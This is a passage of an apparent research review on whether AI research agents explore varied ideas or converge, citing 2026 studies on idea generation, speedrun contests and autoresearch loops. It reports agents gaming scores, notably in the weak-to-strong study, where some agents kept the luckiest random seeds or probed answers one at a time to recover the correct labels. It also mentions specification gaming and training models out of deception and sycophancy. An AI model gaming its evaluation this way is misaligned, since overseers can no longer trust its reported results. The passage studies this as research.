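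These results support rewarding intermediate steps, but not doing without objectives. In both simulations, people chose which tasks to reward, and the simpler tasks were good foundations for the harder ones. Lenski and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may think they "stacked the deck", and reply that evolutionary theory requires this kind of foundation. When Arthur and Polak replaced their intermediate goals with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. A search for a distant target needs intermediate finds that help reach it, and variety alone doesn't guarantee them.

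Arthur and Polak also found that with a longer and more general list of needs, the program built a wider range of components but was slow to reach any particular complex one. Some runs took over 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder. If the intermediate steps are already known, it is probably better to aim for them directly. But hand-made curricula failed on POET's hardest obstacle courses, so knowing the right steps is often the difficult part.

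### Why more combinations may not mean better ones

So far a combination has either worked or not, but researchers also want their best result to improve. When the economist Paul Romer discussed the huge number of possible combinations at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) takes up this objection by treating the quality of each combination as a random draw and asking how fast the best one found so far improves.

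After *K* independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. The size of the improvement depends on how rare extreme values are. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution of people's heights, very high values are extremely rare. In a thick-tailed one, such as the Pareto distribution often used for large fortunes, they are much more common. The table gives the value that one draw in *K* exceeds, which is a good guide to the best of *K* draws:

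| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

Making ten thousand times as many attempts about doubles the best result under the normal distribution, but multiplies it by a hundred under the Pareto distribution. In the normal case, a program could therefore keep producing new combinations at a steady rate while its best result barely improved.

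Jones's main result is that a growing supply of ingredients can make up for thin tails, which make great recipes rare. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* recipes. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion. With exponential tails, this makes the best recipe twice as good, because its quality grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and that logarithm is proportional to *N*. With normal tails, the best recipe becomes about 41% better. Exponential growth in the number of ingredients therefore produces exponential growth in the quality of the best recipe.

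This requires researchers to evaluate all those recipes, at least roughly. Jones suggests that they can reject a recipe like chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, and spend time only on the promising recipes. If every combination needed a real experiment, testing could not keep up with the number of combinations, and improvement would slow.

Jones also assumes that each recipe's quality is independent of the others, and leaves the case where similar recipes have similar quality for later work. Related recipes carry some of the same information, so a million variations on one idea are worth much less than a million independent draws. But a skilled researcher could use those similarities to decide which recipes to try next.

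### The same quantities in machine learning

In machine learning, the parts include network designs, optimisers, datasets and training methods. One new part can lead to many others. For example, researchers combined attention with existing methods for translation, language modelling and protein folding. To predict whether this will continue, we would need to know the quantities in the theory, but most of them are unmeasured.

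| Quantity | Meaning in machine learning | What we know |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of methods available to combine | Countable, but the total depends on how finely one divides them |
| Success rate | Share of new combinations that help | Unmeasured for the field, since few people publish failures |
| ν | How many new ideas a discovery makes possible | Unmeasured |
| ρ | How much a discovery draws people back to the same idea | Visible in citations and shared code, but not on a scale comparable with ν |
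| Thickness of the tail | How far the best ideas exceed ordinary ones | Some evidence from small models |

The evidence on tails comes mainly from tests by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's projected gain was far larger than any other. This looks more like a thick tail than a thin one, which would make extra attempts more valuable. But one exceptional discovery is weak evidence about how often others will occur. The gains in those tests also overlapped, which a model of independent draws would not account for.

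Success may raise ρ. Chips designed for transformers make another transformer variant easier to try than an unfamiliar design. A field could then slow down even if the number of possible discoveries kept growing, because researchers would devote more of their attempts to what they already know.

AI could change ν and ρ in either direction. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they work. AI makes them easier, so automating more research tasks at first encourages firms to try them. But AI also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, which leaves less time to profit from it. So under some conditions, firms beyond a certain level of automation go back to small, quick improvements. This mechanism depends on commercial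 rivalry, so it may apply less to one laboratory directing thousands of its own agents.

Bazzichi and colleagues also review evidence on human scientists who use AI. One study of the natural sciences found that these scientists published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. Another found that AlphaFold 2 drew basic research towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. AI can evidently draw research into neglected areas when it supplies a missing part, but it can also concentrate research on familiar ones.

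Economic forecasts of AI progress depend on some of the same unknown quantities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the returns to research and the role of research taste among those that still need to be measured or modeled, and proposes surveys and field experiments inside AI companies. Researchers with better taste have a higher success rate because they skip combinations that aren't worth testing.

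Research agents should make these quantities easier to estimate, because their logs can record every failed attempt. An experimenter could plot the number of different ideas against the number of attempts and see how quickly the curve flattens, but would need a long run to distinguish slowing from exhaustion. After about 8,400 draws, the urn with ν = 2 has produced 100 colours, and only about one draw in 170 is new. The next hundred draws would more likely than not produce no new colours, although the urn would still hold about 200 undrawn ones.

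## Do today's AI research agents spread out or converge?

A quick way to look for such a slowdown is to have agents write many research ideas without testing them. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas this way and compared them with human papers. Other groups have let agents run thousands of real experiments, which takes far longer but shows whether the ideas work.

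### Ideas on paper

Tang and Yang sorted papers from 12 fields of science into 155 research areas, based on the earlier work each paper cited. They then gave each agent five related papers from one area and asked for a new idea. The simplest of their five agent designs made a single request to a language model. The other four could search for more papers, and they criticised their own ideas, discussed them or ran tournaments between them. Tang and Yang asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before".

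Tang and Yang measured variety with a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Each list defines a direction, and the distance between two lists is 0 when their directions match and grows as the angle between them widens. The breadth of a collection is the average distance between all pairs of texts in it.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
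|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers themselves. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

The difference in breadth is only 7.5%, but AI ideas were less varied for all five agent designs, all five language models and 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics as the exception. Some of the difference probably comes from the set-up. An idea based on five papers is likely to fall between them, and points in the middle of a cloud are closer together than points at its edges. The second row has a similar problem, because a human paper had to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, and could be about something different.

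Going further from the starting papers did not make the ideas more varied. Agent Laboratory's ideas were almost as far from those papers as the human papers were, with a distance of 0.382, but they had the lowest breadth of any design, at 0.541. Its agents seem to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction.

GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, produced the narrowest set of ideas, with a breadth of 0.518. Its ideas resembled papers cited about as often as the human follow-up work, and the other four models did worse on this measure. But the measure is only a rough guide to quality, because the citations of similar papers only weakly predict a paper's own citations.

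Tang and Yang also checked what was new in each idea. About 90% of the ideas included a method that the starting papers did not contain, but only 10.5% asked a new research question.

### Proposals for a year that had already happened

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent could search a library of tens of thousands of papers from one area, such as code generation, before writing a research proposal. The library only included papers up to the end of 2025, and the study compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same area between January and August 2026. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

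To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model judged which parts of similar documents matched, and rarer kinds of match were given more weight. The score is the weighted share of parts from the human papers that matched at least one proposal.

Human papers don't match one another very often either. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, they scored 13.6%. Zhong and colleagues treat such scores as the human level, and the agents averaged 18% of it. The agents did somewhat better at citing the same literature as the human papers, reaching 26% of the human level.

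The main test compared sets of 300 proposals with as many as 5,188 human papers, so the human papers had many more chances to match one another. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals in each area as there were human papers, up to 17 times the original number. The models' scores rose slowly, then levelled off well below the human level.

This is the nearest these studies come to a curve showing ideas running out, but it measures matches with human work, not the number of distinct ideas. An agent could therefore score badly and still keep producing ideas that nobody else had. The agents also had less information than a person writing in July 2026, who could build on papers from that spring.

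Zhong and colleagues measured repetition separately. In the next table, a score of 100 means that no proposal shared any part with similar proposals by the same model. The last column shows results when each agent received a topic and agents in the second round could also read proposals from the first.

| Machine learning systems | Agents chose their own topic | Agents received a topic |
|---|---|---|
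| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9 | 78.0 |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6 | 84.6 |

The human papers scored 85.0. When agents chose their own topics, they kept choosing similar ones. Giving them topics made their proposals much more varied. K2 Horizon almost reached the human score, but the comparison favors it because its 300 proposals had fewer chances to overlap than the 5,188 human papers.

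The extra variety hardly brought the proposals closer to what people went on to do. K2 Horizon's score for matching human ideas rose from 0.9% to 1.3%.

### What expert reviewers thought

A proposal that matches no human paper might be a good idea that everyone has overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to score 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without telling them which were which.

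| Score out of 100 | AI proposals | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 58 | 63 |
| Feasibility | 64 | 75 |
| Expected success | 50 | 71 |
| Overall | 39 | 49 |

The proposals were almost as well presented as the papers, but reviewers were much less confident that the proposals would work. Reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the human papers, so they may also have marked proposals down for seeming artificial.

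Half of the proposals had no human counterpart, and reviewers gave these an average of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for the rest. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities, which is probably true of most of them. But reviewers can judge only how promising an idea looks, and the stepping-stone argument is that some of the most useful finds look unpromising. To find out whether any of these proposals were stepping stones, someone would have to run the experiments and then try to build on the results.

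### A habit of combining

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) examined the kinds of research ideas language models propose. The study started with 11,683 human-written papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model picked out four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed its own idea.

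Another model labelled every human and AI idea by the gap it was meant to fill and the kind of method it used, with seven possible labels for the gap and seven for the method.

| Label | Human ideas | AI ideas, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: existing work is disconnected and needs a bridge | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

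Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at its main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34% of ideas from the two models they examined most closely, compared with about 2% of ideas from people. People used "replace" about ten times as often as the models did.

Reasoning before answering raised the share of bridging ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

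The task itself encourages this kind of answer, because a model asked to find a gap across half a dozen papers is likely to suggest connecting them. Chen and colleagues got similar results with other wordings of the prompt, but the models still started from a handful of papers. The human authors weren't given that list, and they had years of experience and failed experiments to draw on.

A preference for combining isn't a fault in itself, since most of the new anti-allergy drugs in Teng's data also combined known parts. The concern is that a fixed set of parts eventually runs out of new combinations. Replacing a component, or separating two things previously treated as one, can give later researchers a new part. Connecting two existing methods without changing either is less likely to produce one.

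One of Zhong and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference. Mixture-of-experts models can waste a lot of time loading the components they need for each word into memory. In a 2026 paper, human researchers retrained the part of the network that chooses components so that it would reuse ones already loaded. One AI proposal left the network unchanged and added a separate system to predict which components to load next. Another proposal from the same language model was to retrain the part that chooses components. The model could evidently produce the human approach, so a narrow set of answers doesn't show that it can't produce the missing ones.

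### Twenty attempts at the same data

Agents showed much more variety in a data analysis study. In an earlier experiment, 73 teams of social scientists had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams made very different choices about which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical methods to use. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did it 20 times with no memory of its earlier attempts.

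The table compares the agents with 20 of the human teams. Overlap is the number of choices two analyses share, divided by the number of choices that appear in at least one of them.

| Group | Analyses | Median overlap between two analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | about 0.45 |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | about 0.45 |
| Codex | 359 | 0.70 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. The figures support the claim about Claude Code, which ran three times as many analyses as the human teams and varied them about as much. They give much weaker support to the claim about Codex, whose analyses were far more alike. The two agents also had more in common with each other (median overlap 0.55) than with the human teams (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

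The agents' plans also varied in different ways from the human teams' plans. Many of the agents' plans included statistical methods and checks that no human plan mentioned, but the human teams spread their choices of countries more evenly.

The task probably explains much of the contrast with the other studies. Here people supplied the question, and statisticians already know many reasonable ways to answer it, which an agent can try one by one. Tang and Yang's agents were also much better at varying their methods than their questions. An agent could therefore be thorough within a project and still keep choosing similar projects.

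### Limits of comparing ideas with papers

Most of the models in these comparisons were small or mid-sized. Four of Tang and Yang's five models have 8 to 35 billion parameters, and Zhong and colleagues mostly used fast, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. It isn't clear whether stronger models would be more varied. GPT-5.4 was the narrowest in one study, but in Chen and colleagues' study, two of the more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closest to matching the spread of human ideas.

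Using text to measure ideas raises the same difficulty as choosing a behaviour space for novelty search. Two proposals can share most of their vocabulary but differ in the one step that determines whether they work, or use the same method but look different because they concern different applications. Sorting ideas into seven categories avoids some of this problem but hides all the differences within a category.

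Human papers are also an imperfect baseline because researchers had already dropped many weaker ideas and reviewers had rejected others, while the studies kept nearly every idea that an agent produced. Ideas that resemble human papers aren't necessarily good, either. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings from reviewers, possibly because vague proposals are easier to match.

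Most importantly, the human papers came from thousands of people with different training and interests, while each set of AI ideas came from one model answering the same request many times. A single scientist writing 300 proposals about code generation would repeat themselves too. The comparison is fair if a few models are going to replace much of a research community, but it doesn't show that a model is less inventive than a person.

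### Ten thousand training runs

Recursive's result in the nanoGPT speedrun came from the main track, where contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time. On another track, they try to use the fewest training steps, each of which adjusts the model's connections once. Here they can change the optimiser, its settings and the model's starting values, but not the data or the network design.

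Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on the speedrun's second track by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Together they did about 10,000 training runs. The best human entry needed 2,990 steps. Claude Code reduced this to 2,930, a 2% improvement, and Codex reduced it to 2,950.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they got most of their main techniques from people. They could read the contest's public entries, and one of the most important parts of Claude Code's record, an optimiser called Contra-Muon, came from those entries. Claude Code had stopped working, and it found Contra-Muon only because the researchers restarted it, which prompted it to check for new entries. The researchers stepped in about 100 times in total, usually just to ask what an agent was doing.

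In one phase, the researchers required every idea to pass a novelty check. Prime Intellect considered the range of ideas fairly good, but the agents could not get any of them to beat the baseline.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most new ideas also fail when people try them. The agents also made mistakes that would have hidden some good ideas. When they tested a new optimiser, they often kept the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) that suited the old one, then dropped the new optimiser if it did badly. Prime Intellect says the agents may have abandoned one method, SOAP, too early in their first run. A form of SOAP later became part of both agents' best programs.

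In this small, real example, a score misled the search. SOAP scored worse than the familiar method until something else also changed, so an agent that judged it after one change discarded a useful part.

### The same winning ideas in eighteen models

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment on a larger scale and cut off internet access, partly because the earlier agents might have focused too much on other people's entries. It ran 18 models 153 times in total, using eight GPUs per run. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. By then, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps.

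The next table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists the best run for each model.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run in days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
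| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Almost every model found the same successful ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled published ones, such as limiting how much the model's weights can change in one step, or averaging the weights near the end of training.

The models differed much more in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result or a crash they had caused. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results, retried rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together. A simple hill climber would have rejected each change on its own.

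GPT-5.5 did far worse here than it had in May, when it reached 2,950 steps with access to other people's work. The comparison is rough, since in May it also had much more computing time and occasional human help, but it suggests that much of the earlier success depended on outside ideas. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours.

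Prime Intellect says the lack of novelty could be a real limit on the models or a product of the contest. The second explanation is plausible because the rules allow only a few kinds of change, and all the models had learned from much of the same literature. If only a few ideas work under those rules, any competent researcher should find them. In the August runs, the models tried similar ideas and had success with similar ones, but the overlap in what worked is therefore less worrying than the overlap in what they tried.

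### People and agents on the same track

The speedrun's main track shows what people can do with a fixed score. In April, METR classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In the first 20 records, the only new idea invented for the contest was the Muon optimiser, which developers later used in much larger models. The other 19 records imported or adapted existing techniques. A third of the later records were based on new inventions.

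So people on this track became more inventive once they had used the obvious techniques from elsewhere, even though the score stayed the same. But imported ideas accounted for most of the progress, at least while there were plenty left to import. They made training 6.7 times as fast overall, compared with 1.6 times for invented ones.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none introduced an invention. METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas, because four cases are too few and many recent human records were similar. One of the agents found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

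METR (2026) then ran six agents itself, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. The agents started from a record set in March. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to improve on it, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Recursive's system, by comparison, gained just under 3% over a newer record.

METR estimates very roughly that each 1% improvement takes people $2,500 of labour, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. METR also thinks its set-up spent money on unnecessary experiments. Prime Intellect cites a similar result from the company Intology, whose agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in 2.7 days.

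METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had produced around 650 versions of the program, most of which varied the same few settings. One exception, a faster way of loading the training data, was the maintainer's favourite. GPT-5.5 found it by measuring where the program was losing time.

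### How agents can agree and still make progress

Individual agents can make the same amount of progress whether their ideas are similar or different. Suppose ten agents each find eight improvements. The group has eight improvements in total if they all find the same ones, and 80 if they all find different ones. Each agent's score could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from a high score how much a second agent would add.

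Fable 5's result shows that one agent can make a lot of progress with known ideas, and the overlap between models suggests that running the other 17 added few new ideas. Adding more agents of the same kind would help mainly by testing ideas faster. Faster testing could still matter a lot, because much of Fable 5's advantage over the weaker models came from better testing.

Progress over a longer run depends on how much improvement the known ideas can still yield. Fable 5's best run saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next seven and a half days or so. In METR's tests, the newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same improvement. Both results look like the slowing case in the urn model, where finds keep coming but each one takes more effort.

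However, some slowing would happen even with unlimited ideas, since agents are likely to find the easiest savings first. Human progress on the main track seems to have slowed less. METR found that each 1% improvement took people about the same effort as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. That estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about the rest. It also describes dozens of people who could learn from one another over more than a year, while each agent worked alone for a few days.

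Results from the step-counting track support the same conclusion. The agents set a record of 2,930 steps in May, and public contributors, some of whom may also have used AI, lowered it to 2,600 by August. The best of the August agents came within 126 steps of 2,600 without access to those contributions.

Stronger models may also bring in ideas that weaker ones don't. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a small image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes to an existing program, while Fable added a new scheme for progressive resizing (training on small images before larger ones). The general technique is several years old, so this was closer to a good adaptation than an invention, but many of the human records on the nanoGPT speedrun were adaptations too.

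## Why do research agents converge, and what prevents it?

Research agents could converge for at least four reasons:

- They often run on the same language model, which tends to prefer the same ideas every time.
- Most keep only the changes that raise a single score, which favours whatever kind of change raises it most reliably.
- They copy what has already worked, from their own records or from other agents' results.
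- They may choose questions that are easy to test over questions that matter more.

In 2026, several groups tried to prevent convergence, and their results give some idea of how much each cause matters.

### The same model and a single score

A shared model can give similar ideas even to people with different backgrounds. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave a Claude model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers got nearly identical suggestions, all four about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. The other 20 suggestions were distinct, so the effect was mild, but a researcher who saw only their own suggestion could not have noticed it.

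Xu and colleagues then wrote a program that chooses research directions to suggest to a whole group and penalises any that resemble those already chosen. For 95 researchers, this lowered the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match from 0.663 to 0.608. The suggestions suited the researchers almost as well as before, according to a language model. The test covered only suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the more varied ones would lead to better research.

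Research agents very often use a single score to choose which work to pursue. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers and code repositories and audited 21 systems in detail. In 17 of the 21 (81%), one score determined what the system kept, ranked highest or continued with. The other four used more evidence, such as written reflections on failed attempts, but still reduced it to one internal judgement.

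The 21 systems aren't a random sample. Several are variations on Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a short public program that has a language model edit training code and keeps each edit that improves the score. The audit also left out systems built for particular sciences, such as Robin, which has laboratories test its candidate drugs. The 81% therefore describes a popular design. The audit did not measure whether that design makes ideas narrower.

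### Different code, same idea

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the narrowing directly by running an autoresearch agent, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7, on four tasks: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, teaching a model to solve school maths problems, and improving the prompts for a fixed model. Each experiment lasted at most five minutes.

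One measure of variety in the agent's edits was how much the changed lines of code differed from one another. For a second measure, a language model summarised the purpose of each edit in a sentence, and a program grouped similar sentences. Over 500 iterations, the code changes stayed as varied as at the start, but the number of groups in use fell by 50% to 70%.

In the first task, the first 50 or so iterations included changes to the optimiser, the network design and the data. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the optimiser's settings or the learning-rate schedule. One of them lengthened a warm-up period from 200 steps to 220. Measuring variety by the changed lines would not have revealed this narrowing, much as the MAP-Elites archives that recorded compass directions looked full while the robots stayed in the trap.

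He and colleagues explain the narrowing as a feedback loop. The language model starts out proposing familiar kinds of change more often. Small adjustments also pass the acceptance test more reliably than structural changes, which can bring larger gains but often make the result worse. The model reads the list of accepted edits before making its next proposal, so it suggests more edits like them.

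A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 60% of proposals are small adjustments and 40% are structural changes, and the test accepts 30% of the adjustments and 10% of the structural changes. Adjustments then make up 82% of accepted edits. If each new round of proposals has the same proportions as the edits accepted in the round before, that share rises to 93% in the second round and 98% in the third. This would happen even if the largest possible improvement were structural.

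Making the model's choices more random barely helped, as the number of groups still fell by 61% on average, compared with 68% for the ordinary loop. Changing the model did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B also narrowed on the one task where He and colleagues tried them.

### Gains that don't carry over

Narrowing can be useful, because a search that has found the right approach should concentrate on it. To check whether this had happened, He and colleagues also measured progress on related tests that the agent never saw. A model that really gets better at school maths, for example, should also improve on other maths and science questions. After 300 iterations, the score the agent was trying to raise (the in-loop metric) had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as scores on these held-out tests.

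The held-out tests seem fair. When the researchers applied 12 edits from published training recipes, an average of 93% of the gain carried over to those tests. For 8 edits designed only to exploit the in-loop metric, an average of 11% carried over.

They also ran a much simpler search that picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start. The table compares this random search with the ordinary loop and with the remedy described below. The held-out gains are approximate because each is the average in-loop gain multiplied by the average share that carried over.

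| Task | Ordinary loop, in-loop gain | Ordinary loop, held-out gain | Random edits, held-out gain | With the remedy, held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (fall in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| School maths (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompts (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

The random search achieved nearly as much real improvement as the loop that learned from its earlier results. On these tasks, adapting mostly raised the agent's in-loop metric.

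### A remedy in three parts

He and colleagues added three parts to the loop:

1. **Reweighting.** The model suggests eight edits at a time, and the program favours kinds that have been rare among recent accepted edits. If optimiser changes made up 50% of these and data changes 5%, a data change is ten times as likely to be chosen as an optimiser change.
2. **Memory.** The program stores descriptions of the last 200 accepted edits and rejects any new suggestion that closely resembles one of them.
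3. **A gate.** Every ten iterations, the program compares the in-loop gain with the gain on held-out tests. If the gap is too large, it goes back to an earlier version of the code. This happened about three times per run.

They tested the parts separately and together:

| Version | In-loop gain compared with the ordinary loop | Share of gain that carried over | Fall in the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
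| Ordinary loop | 100% | 44% | 68% |
| Reweighting only | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| Memory only | 98% | 61% | 39% |
| Gate only | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| Reweighting and memory | 99% | 71% | 28% |
| All three | 98% | 79% | 21% |

Memory preserved more variety than any other single part. Under the feedback explanation as He and colleagues set it out, memory should have helped only modestly, and less than reweighting. Their experiments support the idea that the loop reinforces itself, but they don't establish which step matters most.

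The gate increased held-out gains the most but left most of the narrowing in place. It helps by undoing edits that exploit the score, so narrowing and overfitting are partly separate problems. But even more of the gain carried over with reweighting and memory together than with the gate, without using any held-out results, so variety was useful in itself in this experiment.

Since the gate reads some held-out results, the researchers kept a further set of tests that no part of the program could use. The share carried over on those tests rose from 41% to 74%, so the improvement doesn't depend on the gate's access to held-out results. In a single longer run of 1,000 iterations, the ordinary loop kept narrowing, while the version with the remedy stayed nearly as varied as at iteration 300.

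### Nine agents with different starting directions

Convergence can also happen across a team. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small-scale version of an AI safety problem that people may one day face, which is how to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents had to train a stronger model using only labels from a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

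The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.75.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

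The comparison is less one-sided than the scores suggest, because the people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent their own and submit unlimited answers for scoring. Some agents abused the unlimited scoring by trying many random starting values and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer at a time to work out the correct labels.

The nine agents could read one another's findings and copy one another's code. When they chose their own approaches, they soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. When each started with a different broad direction, they stayed more varied, made faster progress and reached a higher final score. This is encouraging, but each condition had only one team.

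The discoveries were also hard to transfer. The best method also worked on maths and programming tasks, but another failed on programming. Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods (it had scored 0.78) on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within noise. They suspect they set it up badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own preferences.

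### When different starting ideas didn't help

Anthropic's next study, published in August, suggests the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents again shared their results. They converged strongly. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

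This time the winning methods for all ten behaviours carried over to a test the agents had never seen, probably because each score combined three to five benchmarks and a method had to improve all of them. When a team had only one benchmark for resisting instructions hidden in text, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second, similar benchmark and lowered the score on a third. Using several benchmarks seems to protect well against overfitting, but it did not stop the agents from converging.

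The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. They started each of 30 runs with one of these ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar.

A further test compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each, working on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Some teams got no human idea, some shared a single idea, and in others each of the five agents got a different one.

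The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is higher when a team spreads its attempts more evenly over more kinds of method. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over 3.7 kinds of method, while teams sharing one idea started at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 kinds. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and later all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 kinds. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though not by a clear margin.

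The two studies are compatible if variety helps only when it lasts. In the April study, the different directions kept the agents working on different approaches. In the August study, each agent had to start with its human idea but could drop it, and the agents soon converged on the same method. The April directions were also broad, while the August ideas were detailed proposals. Wen and colleagues had noticed in early tests that lists of specific ideas worked much worse than broad directions.

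The August problems may also have needed less exploration. Researchers had already published good techniques for them, and each method had to train within about 30 minutes on one chip, so settling on a known technique may have been sensible. The April result could be partly luck. The August study had many more runs, so it is the stronger evidence, at least against the idea that a varied start is enough.

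An earlier benchmark, *MLRC-Bench* (2025), also found that giving an agent extra ideas, from people or AI, did not consistently improve its results. It used GPT-4o, a much weaker model, which may have struggled to carry out good ideas.

Stopping agents from sharing results might preserve variety, but it could slow them down. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run, the best method closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. They ran each version once, and repeated runs of the same version could differ by more than those 6 percentage points.

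### Making agents stay with a question

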